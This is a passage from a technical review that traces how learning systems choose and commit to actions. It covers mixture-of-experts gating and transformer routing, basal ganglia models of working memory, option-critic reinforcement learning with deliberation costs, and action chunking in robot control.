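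These studies measure how well agents learn and how close they stay to their set points, but not how long their bouts last or how often they turn back halfway. The 2025 review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes the sub-agents of the 2023 article as competing during action selection, but in the 2022 design an action can have the highest total without being ranked first by any module. Dulberg and colleagues regard the simple sum as a starting point, and propose replacing it with another learner that adjusts the weight of each drive as circumstances change.

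## Mixture-of-experts gating

The idea of a learned arbiter, which Dulberg and colleagues propose for their drives, is much older. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described one. When one network learns several subtasks, learning one tends to disturb the others. The paper therefore divides the work among several small networks, called experts, and a gating network learns which expert should handle each input. The experts correspond to controllers, and the gating network is a central arbiter. Many large language models now use gates of this type, usually called routers.

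### How the experts come to differ

For each input, the gating network scores every expert and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights *p*ᵢ. The simplest way to train the system is to blend the experts' outputs using these weights and reduce the error of the blend. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this makes the experts cooperate instead of specializing. Suppose the correct output is 10 and two equally weighted experts produce 8 and 12. Both experts are wrong, but training changes neither because their blend has no error.

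They therefore treat the weights as the probabilities of using one expert alone, so each expert has to produce the whole answer. If *e*ᵢ is the squared error of expert *i*, the loss is

*E* = −log Σ *p*ᵢ exp(−*e*ᵢ/2).

Training then corrects each expert in proportion to its error times its share of the credit,

*h*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(−*e*ᵢ/2) / Σ *p*ⱼ exp(−*e*ⱼ/2).

If two experts have equal gate weights and squared errors of 0.2 and 1.0, the exponentials of minus half those errors are 0.905 and 0.607, so the first expert's share is 0.905/1.512, or about 0.60. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, show that training changes each gate score in proportion to the difference between the expert's share and its current weight. With a learning rate of 1, the first score rises by about 0.1 and the second falls by the same amount, so the first expert's weight goes from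 0.50 to 0.55. If the errors stayed the same, ten updates would bring it to 0.82.

Calculating the shares requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. After training, the gate has to use the input alone to predict which expert will do well.

The loss makes the experts compete most strongly when their errors are large. If two equally weighted experts are 2 and 3 units off, a loss that averages their squared errors gives them corrections of 2 and 3, so the worse one learns faster. The competitive loss gives corrections of 1.85 and 0.23. An expert that happens to start with slightly smaller errors on one type of input therefore learns that type quickly and receives more of it.

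Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels recorded from 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while single networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. The mixtures and the single networks all classified 90% of the test cases correctly. At first all the experts in a mixture moved toward the same average solution, but then chance differences led some to concentrate on one pair of similar vowels and some on the other. Each mixture ended up using only two or three experts, whether it started with four or eight.

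Nowlan and Hinton (1990) found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that how the experts divide a task depends heavily on what information the gate receives. In their vowel experiments, the experts usually received only the main frequencies of the sound, while the gate received other information, such as who was speaking. When the speaker's identity was available, the mixture had an error rate of 4.6%, compared with 6.2% for a single network.

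Jacobs and Jordan applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to move various payloads along a set path. Six experts could control the arm, and the gate received the identity of the payload but not its mass. The system learned faster than a single network and assigned different experts to light, medium and heavy payloads. The gate had no memory, but its choice of expert stayed the same during a movement because its input, the payload's identity, did not change.

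### Top-k routing in transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or parts of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token.

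*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) set out the basic procedure for a sparse router, one that leaves most experts inactive.

1. The router multiplies the vector that represents the token by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. During training it adds random noise to the scores, which helps to spread tokens among the experts.
3. It keeps the *k* highest scores and applies a softmax to them. All other experts get a weight of zero.
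4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

With *k* = 2 and scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, for example, the router selects the first two experts and blends their outputs with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the third score rose from 0.5 to 1.51, that expert would immediately replace the second, because the rule has no hysteresis and any lead, however small, is enough. The 2017 paper calls such jumps "theoretically scary" but reports that they had caused no problems in practice.

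### Router collapse and load balancing

An expert that receives more tokens also gets more training, which can make the router select it even more often. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes two resulting problems. In routing collapse, the router keeps selecting the same few experts and the rest stay undertrained. In computational imbalance, some of the machines that hold the experts have too much work and delay the others. The 1991 mixtures also left most of their experts unused, but this did no harm because two or three were enough to distinguish the four vowels in the task.

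Designers usually respond by adding a second term to the training loss. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the common form, which for *n* experts is

balance loss = *n* Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i* and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. Suppose there are four experts, each token goes to one of them, and the probabilities match the fractions. An even split gives a loss of 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, the loss is 2.08, and if one gets everything, it is 4.

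*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that giving this term more weight evens out the load but can harm the main task, because the pressure to use experts equally may conflict with specialization. For instance, if most of a text is ordinary prose, a router might have to send some of it to an expert better suited to mathematics.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) avoids the extra loss term. It gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score before choosing the top *k*. After each training batch, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. Suppose each adjustment is 0.01, and for some token an overloaded expert scores 0.60 and an underloaded one scores 0.55. After three batches the adjusted scores are 0.57 and 0.58, so the token goes to the underloaded expert.

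The paper reports that models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were better balanced and performed better than with the added loss. According to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025), the method first appeared in the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

In expert-choice routing, the router selects tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. Each expert receives a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. This makes the load even by design, but several experts may receive the same token. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method and also routers that vary the number of active experts with the input.

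### What experts specialize in

The evidence mostly suggests that experts have narrower specialties than whole subjects such as law or medicine. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and sorted the words its experts promoted into between 10 broad categories and 5,000 narrow ones. Late in the network, the experts looked far more specialized when the categories were narrow. One typical job was closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, regardless of the document's subject.

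*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that, in one early layer, some experts handled themes such as weather and education and others handled possessives and superlatives. The layer before it dealt with spelling, and a later one dealt with tense and abstract meaning. Two types of router produced experts of similar quality when trained with the same procedure, so the procedure mattered more than the router.

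Routing also depends on context. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which used very small experts, 86% of the experts selected for the same token differed when the surrounding text had a different meaning. According to the 2025 survey, routers that make one decision for a whole input tend to group experts by topic or type of discourse, while routers that decide token by token produce finer divisions.

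These results don't show whether a second training run would divide the work the same way. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, tested this with small networks that learned 82 cognitive tasks. Each of the three layers had a small expert, a larger one and a connection that did no processing. They measured how much the network relied on its larger experts for each task, then correlated these measurements across 20 training runs.

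| Training method | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 |
| With a cost for using larger experts | 0.15 |
| With the cost reduced while the network performs a task badly | 0.71 |
| With the same adjusted cost and random removal of lightly used experts | 0.51 |

With standard training, the tasks that relied on the larger experts varied almost unpredictably from one run to the next. The experts were also poorly separated. Blocking those that contributed less than 2.5% to a layer's output cut accuracy from 98% to about 16%. Randomly removing experts during training reduced the drop to about ten percentage points, though from a lower starting accuracy of about 86%.

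After training, the networks with all these additions used more complex experts for harder tasks. Cook and colleagues compare this with how the brain uses cortical and subcortical systems for tasks of different difficulty. These were small recurrent networks, so the correlations can't be carried over to large language models. But the experiments do show that a router and a set of unequal experts are not enough to produce a stable division of labor.

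### Is a router like the basal ganglia?

A router and the basal ganglia both use signals from outside a set of channels to control which of them contribute to an output. Training sets the router's matrix, and Redgrave and colleagues similarly expect learning to adjust the weights that determine salience. A router with *k* above 1 always releases several channels at once. The GPR model can also do this, but in that model it counts as a fault.

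The analogy fails because eating and drinking serve different needs, and more time spent on one leaves less for the other. The experts in a language model differ only in skill and are all trained to reduce the same loss, so using the expert that handles a token best sacrifices no other goal.

In the two-resource problem, a gate that receives only hunger and thirst cannot fully copy the agent that had an inertia bonus of 0.2. Suppose one expert always outputs "eat" and the other always outputs "drink". In each cycle, the agent has a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9 twice, once midway through eating and once midway through drinking. The gate is trained to choose a different expert each time, although its inputs are the same, so it settles at 0.5 for each. If it also receives the agent's location, it can reproduce the whole cycle.

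Even then, the original agent weighed hunger against thirst using its scores and bonus, and the gate only learned the result.

A router also chooses experts again for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. The models in the 2024 load-balancing paper chose 6 of 64 experts, which allows about 75 million combinations per layer. A standard router does not store its previous choice, but the token's vector carries information about the preceding text, so a long passage on one subject may well keep using similar experts. As with the robot arm, that persistence would come from the input. Cook and colleagues used recurrent networks as routers, and these could in principle remember earlier choices.

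Load balancing discourages one expert from winning for long, but how strongly depends on whether the balance is measured over a batch or a single sequence. Suppose a batch contains two documents of equal length, and a router with two experts sends all of the first document to one and all of the second to the other. The split is even over the whole batch, so the balance loss is 1, its minimum, but measured within each document the loss is 2, its maximum. The 2024 survey computes the loss over a batch, which allows long runs with one expert, while *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information* computes it over a single sequence, which penalizes such runs.

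The adjustable bias resembles the fatigue in Blumberg's animals, since both reduce support for a channel that has been busy. But fatigue ends a behavior that has gone on too long, whereas the bias changes between training batches to spread work among the experts over millions of tokens. The bias does not depend on whether an action succeeded or failed.

A language model may still receive conflicting requests, such as one to be brief and one to explain everything. Nothing in the evidence on specialization suggests that a separate expert represents each request and the router chooses between them.

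### Basal ganglia gating of working memory

The basal ganglia's proposed role in working memory, the ability to hold information and goals in mind while using them, is more closely related to their role in movement. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly explain in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory* that working memory must protect its contents from distraction but also take in new information quickly. A gate reconciles these conflicting demands by staying closed to preserve the contents and opening to update them.

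Groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex can hold information by exciting one another. An early proposal was that dopamine opens a gate that lets new information in, but dopamine reaches the whole prefrontal cortex, so it would be hard to update one item while keeping another. The basal ganglia connect with the frontal cortex through many parallel loops. They could release one loop from inhibition, as they are thought to do for movements, and so update one part of memory without changing the rest.

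In *Making working memory work* (2006), Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank turned this idea into a model that learns when to open each gate. Brief changes in dopamine train the model's gates. O'Reilly and Frank wanted to explain executive control without a homunculus, an imaginary person in the head who makes the decisions.

One of its test tasks shows why the gates have to be selective. A person watches a stream of digits and letters. After a 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and after a 2, it is a B followed by a Y. In the stream 1, B, Y, A, X, the person should respond at the X, which requires keeping the 1 in memory while replacing each letter with the next. With a single gate for the whole memory, storing the first letter would overwrite the 1.

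This kind of gate can give an agent persistence that a router lacks. When the thirsty agent leaves its food, it could store "drink" and close the gate. The stored goal would then keep it walking to the water even if hunger briefly became the larger need. The agent would have to learn, as a separate decision, to open the gate again once its thirst was low or the source proved dry.

The biology is less settled than the example suggests. Hazy and colleagues list several open questions, including how much of the prefrontal cortex each gate controls and whether a gate opens only briefly at the start or stays open while the memory lasts.

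### Gates that transformers learn

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that transformers lack this kind of executive gating. It compares attention, which lets each token draw on information from other tokens, with the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. It argues that deciding when to update a memory and when to keep it stable is a different computational problem, and that the transformer has no module for it.

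However, a trained network may acquire a function that nobody built into it. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer on a task adapted from working-memory research. The network received a sequence of symbols, each assigned to one of two memory registers and accompanied by an instruction to store or ignore it. Each time, the network had to report whether the new symbol matched the one already stored in that register.

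In attention, each token produces a key, which acts like a label, and a query, which specifies the labels to look for. Traylor and colleagues found that in a network with perfect accuracy, keys acted as input gates and queries as output gates. In the second layer, items marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention, compared with 0.4% for items marked "ignore". To confirm that the network used keys and queries this way, they replaced only the keys or only the queries with versions from a slightly altered sequence.

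| Alteration | Part replaced | Effect in every test case |
|---|---|---|
| The stored item is marked "ignore" | Keys | Attention moves away from the item |
| The stored item is assigned to the other register | Keys | Attention moves away from the item |
| The new symbol is assigned to the other register | Queries | Attention moves to the item stored there |

Each change also altered the network's answer accordingly, so these parts caused the behavior.

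The same training did not always produce such gates. Of 20 further networks with different random starting weights, five reached 100% accuracy, and the others scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect networks passed both kinds of replacement test less than halfway through training. Many of the other networks failed these tests, some scoring as low as 49%, so they had probably found another strategy. Traylor and colleagues did not test whether the gates would work with more registers or new symbols. They cite work in which similar networks did well on a simpler memory task but struggled with sequences unlike those in training.

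These results weaken the claim in *The Giant Hippocampus* without refuting it. A transformer can learn to gate information, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. The learned gate also differs from the proposed biological one, which can let new information overwrite a stored item if it opens at the wrong time. In a transformer, every earlier token remains available, and the gate determines which of them later tokens use.

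The task also supplied the instruction to store or ignore, so the network never had to determine whether something was worth keeping, whereas an agent at an empty dish must decide this for itself.

### Weighting systems by their reliability

Researchers have also brought the term "mixture of experts" back to neuroscience as the name for a theory of control. O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues (2021) propose in *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* that several learning systems in the brain each recommend a strategy. In their account, the brain tracks how reliable each system's predictions have been and gives more control to the more reliable systems.

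Researchers have mostly studied two such systems. A model-free system repeats actions that have brought reward before. A model-based system uses knowledge of what leads to what, so it can plan a new route when the old one is blocked. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* uses a related pair and computes reliability from a running average *Ω* of each system's prediction errors. After an error of size |*δ*|, the average changes by

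Δ*Ω* = *η*(|*δ*| − *Ω*),

where *η* is a learning rate. If the largest possible error is 1, the system's reliability is 1 − *Ω*.

Suppose *η* is 0.2, the model-free system has a reliability of 0.8 and the planning system has a reliability of 0.6. Someone then moves the food, and the model-free system makes an error of 1 on each visit to the old place. Its reliability falls to 0.64 after the first visit, which is still above the planner's, and to 0.51 after the second, which is below it. Because of the averaging, a single surprise is not enough to reverse the order. As in Houston and Sumida's model of feeding, this persistence comes from memory held in the quantities being compared.

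The calculation is close to the one from 1991. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, each expert's weight is

exp(−average squared error/*ν*) / the sum of the same term over all experts,

where *ν* sets how sharply the weights respond to errors. With average squared errors of 0.2 and 1.0 and *ν* = 2, the weights are again 0.60 and 0.40. In the 1991 system, these shares trained a gate that then chose from the input. Here, past errors set the weights for the next action directly.

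Brain scans offer some support. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both the model-based and model-free systems, and most closely that of whichever was more reliable at the time. This replicated an earlier result from the same researchers. Scans show correlations, but O'Doherty and colleagues also draw on brain stimulation studies. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest a specific role for the anterior prefrontal cortex.

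These findings complicate the comparison with the basal ganglia. In the model of hippocampal and striatal learning, one of the competing systems is in the striatum, the main input nucleus of the basal ganglia. If the prefrontal cortex weighs that system against others, the basal ganglia are a competitor in this case, not the arbiter.

Researchers haven't settled how the brain measures reliability. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* fitted models with four candidate measures to monkeys' choices, including the size of the prediction error and the difference in value between the options. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, people tended to trust their own experience when it was reliable and copy others when it was not, but some adjusted to reliability much more than others did.

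An agent can also use reliability to decide when to give up. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* proposes that an animal keeps its current task set, the collection of learned rules guiding its behavior, as long as that set's predictions are more likely to match the world than not, and otherwise switches. For the empty dish, suppose the prediction "a bite brings food" has a reliability of 0.9, *η* is 0.2 as before, and the agent stops when reliability drops below 0.5. Three failed bites lower it to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46, and the agent leaves. Successful bites keep reliability high, so a productive meal does not end early, as it can with fatigue.

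O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may control many systems at once, since it appears both when people learn from their own rewards and when they learn from others. In both cases, though, the systems are alternative ways of obtaining the same rewards. If an agent is hungry and thirsty and its predictions about food and water are equally reliable, it can't use reliability to decide which to seek first.

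## Commitment in hierarchical reinforcement learning and robot control

A language model's router chooses its experts again for every token. Hierarchical reinforcement learning does the opposite. A high-level policy picks a course of action, and a lower-level policy carries it out, often for many steps, before the next choice. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the standard description of such a course of action, which they call an option. An option has three parts:

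- an initiation set, the states in which it may start
- a policy, which picks the actions while it runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

In the two-resource problem, an eating option could start only at the food, take a bite at each step and stop when hunger reaches zero. It could also stop after three bites that bring no food, since Sutton and colleagues let the decision to stop depend on everything that has happened since the option began. The termination condition is a release rule, which many simpler selectors lack. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step. The policy over options chooses among the options that can start in the current state. Unlike modules with separate rewards, these options can all work toward the same reward.

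### Finishing an option or reconsidering at every step

In call-and-return execution, the agent follows an option until it ends, then chooses again. With interruption, the agent reconsiders at every step. Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the total reward it can expect from state *s* if it continues option *o* to its end and then follows its usual policy. Let *V*(*s*) be the total if it chooses a new option now. The interrupting agent stops option *o* whenever *V*(*s*) is greater than *Q*(*s*, *o*).

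Sutton and colleagues prove that interruption never lowers the expected reward. Suppose the agent interrupts only once and then finishes every later option. At the interruption it exchanges *Q* for the larger *V*, and nothing else changes, so it does at least as well as it would have without interrupting. The same argument applies to each further interruption.

*Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, tested whether agents do better when they can interrupt a controller before it finishes. One task had seven landmarks, each with a controller that headed straight for it. An agent that went all the way to each landmark took 600 steps to reach the goal. With interruption it cut the corners and took 474, while the best possible path took 425. In another task, one controller brought a weight to rest at position 1 and another at position 2. Moving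 the weight from 0 to 2 took over 200 steps when each controller had to finish and 121 with interruption, because the weight no longer had to stop halfway. The paper presents the result as an answer to the common robotics problem of switching well among existing controllers.

This result is consistent with the two-resource problem, where reconsidering at every step ruined the agent, because that agent compared its needs, which leave out the walk between food and water. *Q* and *V* account for the walk, so an agent with exact values turns around only when the trip is worth it. The proof also assumes that switching carries no penalty beyond those already in the rewards.

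Errors in the value estimates can bring dithering back. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a six-step corridor with food at one end and water at the other. Reaching either gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. After one step toward the water, going for the water has a value of 0.81 and going for the food has a value of 0.656. The water's lead of 0.154 grows with each further step toward it, so an agent with exact values never turns back. But if each estimate can be off by 0.1, the food can appear ahead by up to 0.046, which makes the agent turn around.

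### Why learned options collapse

Sutton and colleagues assumed that someone had already written the options. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn them from the task's reward, with the designer choosing only how many there are. Suppose the agent arrives in a new state while running an option that stops there with probability *β*. The value of arriving is

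*U* = (1 − *β*)*Q* + *βV* = *Q* − *βA*,

where *A* = *Q* − *V* is the option's advantage over choosing again. Learning adjusts *β* to increase *U*, so it makes the option last longer where *A* is positive and stop sooner where *A* is negative.

If the policy over options always picks the best one, *V* equals the largest *Q*, and *A* can never be positive. Learning can then raise *β* but never lower it. Over time, the options shrink to single steps, which is called option collapse. This is consistent with successful optimization, because single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind and, by the interruption theorem, constant reconsideration doesn't reduce the expected return.

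Bacon and colleagues noticed that options shrank in their experiments with Atari games, and added 0.01 to the advantage to counter this. With this change and eight options, their agent beat an earlier network without options in three of four games. In a grid of four connected rooms, they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, the agent with options recovered faster than two learners without them.

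The opposite failure occurs when nothing makes an option stop. That option then has to solve the whole task alone, and the policy over options is not used again.

### Charging for a switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave the small addition a justification. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one is cheap, so they charge the agent a deliberation cost *η* each time an option stops. The value of arriving becomes

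*U* = (1 − *β*)*Q* + *β*(*V* − *η*) = *Q* − *β*(*A* + *η*).

Raising *β* now helps only if *A* < −*η*, so the agent should stop the current option only when choosing again is worth more than *Q* + *η*. The deliberation cost is therefore the switching margin, measured in expected reward. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also interprets it as how much better a new option must be to replace the current one. In the corridor, a deliberation cost of 0.05 would keep the agent walking to the water, because the food's apparent lead is only 0.046.

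The two margins correct for different things, though. The margin of 9 in the two-resource problem made up for a walk that the saliences ignored. Exact values already include the walk, so *η* only has to cover what they leave out, such as computing time and errors in the estimates. An agent that also applied the margin of 9 would count the walk twice.

Longer options spread the cost *η* over more steps. If an option continues with probability *κ* at each step and the discount factor is *γ*, the average cost per step is (1 − *γκ*)*η*. With *η* = 0.02 and *γ* = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step costs 0.02 per step, and one that continues with probability 0.9 costs about 0.002 per step.

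Harb and colleagues tested several costs on four Atari games. Without a cost, the options' termination probability quickly rose to 100%. With one, the options in the maze game Amidar lasted through corridors and ended at intersections, where the agent had a decision to make. The table gives the final scores when the termination rule counted only the immediate cost.

| Cost *η* | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
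|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate deliberation cost raised scores in every game, and too high a cost lowered them. But the scores are noisy, and the paper gives only one per setting. When the agent also counted future deliberation costs, it scored 700 in Asterix with a cost of 0.010 and 8,700 with 0.025. A learner of the same type without options beat every score in the table in three of the four games, although it started its games differently. The experiment shows that a deliberation cost can repair much of the harm from option collapse, but it does not show that options improve on ordinary learning.

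The right cost also depends on the size of the rewards. In a game with large rewards, a cost of 0.02 may have almost no effect. Designers of utility scores have the same difficulty with inertia bonuses.

### Newer costs and doubts about options

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that the agent learns for each state. Its target is

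max(0, *Q* of the current option − *Q* of the best other option).

The penalty is high where the current option is clearly best and zero where another option is at least as good. The paper compares it with fixed penalties and with a 2025 method that penalizes an option less the longer it has lasted. After training in the four-rooms environment, every agent always reached the goal, but their routes differed in length.

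| Method | Steps to goal | Options ended | Switches to another option | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost, 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Duration-based cost | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The first row shows that collapse and dithering are different. The agent ended an option 17 times per episode but picked a different one only about 7 times, so it often stopped an option and immediately chose it again. The agent using the duration-based method had the opposite fault. It kept the same option almost throughout and took more than twice as many steps as the agent with no cost.

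The agent with the opportunity cost adapted best to change. In a game where a ball has to get past obstacles, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, this agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for the agent with the fixed cost and 15% for the one with the duration-based cost. All three eventually recovered. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method had only ten runs and success varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points).

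This cost counters collapse by discouraging the agent from ending an option that is already the best. Once another option takes even a tiny lead, the cost's target drops to zero and the agent should switch, so despite its name, the cost is not a switching margin. It wouldn't stop the agent in the corridor from turning around when errors put the food ahead by 0.046, unless the learned cost was still lagging behind its target. A fixed cost protects against such errors but slows the response when the goal actually moves.

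Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, question whether options help because they last more than one step. Option-critic usually performs better with more options. In their four-room experiments, increasing the number of options from one to eight cut the steps to the goal from 963 to 117. When they forced every option to end after one step, the same increase cut the steps almost as much, from 963 to 123.

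They trace the benefit to a fault in learning. The policy inside each option hardly explored, so in about 59% of states it had settled on a wrong action and stopped learning. Adding options didn't improve any single option, but in the version they analyzed in detail, the share of states in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. When they added random actions during the second half of training, a single option needed 55 steps instead of 307, and it improved in all 350 runs.

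This weakens one common argument for options, at least in small navigation tasks. The case for deliberation costs remains open, because Liu and Jing's proof covers only agents that learn when to stop from the task's reward alone. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Discovering Temporal Structure* and conclude that it is still unclear what makes a good division of behavior over time. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies ideas from option-critic to mixture-of-experts models.

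### Dithering in exploration

In reinforcement learning, "dithering" has a second meaning, unrelated to competing needs. A learner often explores by taking a random action now and then, and successive random actions tend to cancel out. Even an agent with a single goal can dither in this sense, by stepping left, then right, then left again without getting far enough to find anything new.

An agent that moves along a straight line and picks a random direction at every step is typically about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, the typical distance is about 32. Keeping each direction for *k* steps multiplies the typical distance by √*k*.

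The difference is greater when the agent mostly follows its current best guess. Suppose it has four actions, acts at random 10% of the time, and has never visited a place ten steps away in the direction it considers worst. It takes each step in that direction with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.025¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 quadrillion. If the agent instead chooses among four options, one of which leads there, and still chooses at random 10% of the time, it has a 2.5% chance of picking that option each time it chooses.

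Sutton and colleagues saw this kind of effect in the four rooms. With options that led to the doorways and a 10% chance of a random choice, the agent reached the goal much faster, even in the first episode. But the designers had built the locations of the doorways into the options, so commitment alone doesn't explain the gain. When the goal was inside a room, an agent with only doorway options did worse in the long run than one that could also take single steps.

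Options that have collapsed to single steps lose this advantage. Commitment can also interfere with exploration. Liu and Jing describe an agent whose high-level policy would try a neglected option, but whose termination rule never ends the current option because it looks better. In the worst case, this agent's losses grow in proportion to time, whereas the losses of an agent that chooses again at every step grow roughly with the logarithm of time. In simple grids, the learned termination rule reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight, when there was more to explore.

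### Robots that act in chunks

Many recent robots are controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, report that one pass through such a model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the robot's joint controllers need a new target position at least every 20 milliseconds. During a 300-millisecond pass, the controllers therefore need at least 15 new targets.

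The usual solution is action chunking. The model predicts a sequence of targets from one observation, typically covering half a second to two seconds, and the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. Below the model, a control loop running at up to 1,000 cycles a second turns each target into force. Some designs add a slower planner above the model that breaks the task into subgoals for it.

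A chunk is a stricter commitment than an option. An option's policy observes the world at every step, so an agent walking to the water can go around an obstacle without giving up on drinking. A chunk fixes the movements in advance. If someone bumps the robot partway through, only the joint control loop responds, and it pushes back toward the planned position whether or not that position is still appropriate.

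The designer can limit this commitment without changing the model. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the number of actions in a chunk (the prediction horizon) from the number the robot carries out before it replans (the execution horizon). A robot might predict 50 actions, carry out 10 and discard the rest. It then reacts sooner, but needs more computation and must join separately generated chunks more often.

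The joins between chunks can bring dithering back. If people trained the robot by showing it how to reach past a cup, some on the left and some on the right, a new chunk may go right when the last one started left. Zhang and Deng describe three remedies. The first averages overlapping chunks, which could send the arm into the cup, a problem that can also arise when a robot adds two steering commands. The second generates several candidates and keeps the one that best fits the current movement, which amounts to hysteresis. The third keeps the actions that will run while the model is computing and generates the rest to follow them.

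*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) objects that tying new actions to old ones makes the robot less reactive, so any method that does this replaces the execution horizon with another setting that has the same drawback.

### How long should a chunk be?

Even with unlimited computing power, replanning at every step isn't always best. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that chooses partly at random can interrupt its own movement each time it draws a new action. It calls the resulting loss "jittering". Longer chunks of actions reduce this loss, but they rely on predictions that may turn out wrong.

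*GaussVLA* (2026) measured the trade-off in CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm tries to complete up to five tasks in a row. The arm completed an average of 1.47 tasks with chunks of 10 actions and 1.65 with chunks of 20. The share of attempts that completed all five rose from zero to 6.3%. With chunks of 50, every measure got worse because errors built up and distant actions were harder to predict. The developers still use chunks of 10 by default because they let the robot replan more often. For this test, they trained the model on only a tenth of the data, so the best chunk length could differ in a fully trained robot.

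No single execution horizon seems to suit every task. *PACE* (2026) reports that the best horizon for one task doesn't carry over to others or to real robots, so it sets the horizon for each chunk from the speed of the predicted movement. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) uses the model's attention instead. Its robot commits to longer horizons while reaching through free space and shorter ones while grasping or placing an object. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) has the robot predict a new chunk at every step but keep the older ones, so at each step it can choose between an action based on new information and one that continues an earlier plan.

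These methods adjust commitment to the phase of the movement, much as the busy signals in Prescott and colleagues' foraging robot did. During a grasp, however, the busy signal increased commitment so that the robot wouldn't abandon the grasp, while these methods reduce it by shortening the horizon, so that the robot can correct the movement of its fingers. A robot can need both, because it can persist with a goal while changing its movements.

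### Two rates and the levels of the brain

Harb and colleagues note that their division between slow choice and execution that takes little computation matches models of the prefrontal cortex, in which slow planning chooses a course of action and fast habits carry it out. Zhang and Deng propose a more detailed parallel with robots. In their account, the prefrontal cortex sets the goal, as a planner does, and candidate movements compete in the premotor cortex. The brainstem then sends commands to start walking and set the speed, and circuits in the spinal cord produce the rhythm of the steps. This resembles a high-level policy that starts an option, which then selects the individual actions.

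The brain's lowest levels do more than a robot's joint controllers, however. When something pulls on a limb, a spinal reflex responds within about 30 milliseconds, and a response through the cortex follows 20 to 30 milliseconds later. If an object slips, touch signals tighten the grip within about 75 milliseconds, sooner than vision could. Each motor neuron adds up commands from the cortex, the brainstem and these reflexes, so a correction doesn't have to wait for the current movement to end. A robot in the middle of a chunk usually can't respond to a slipping cup in a comparable way.

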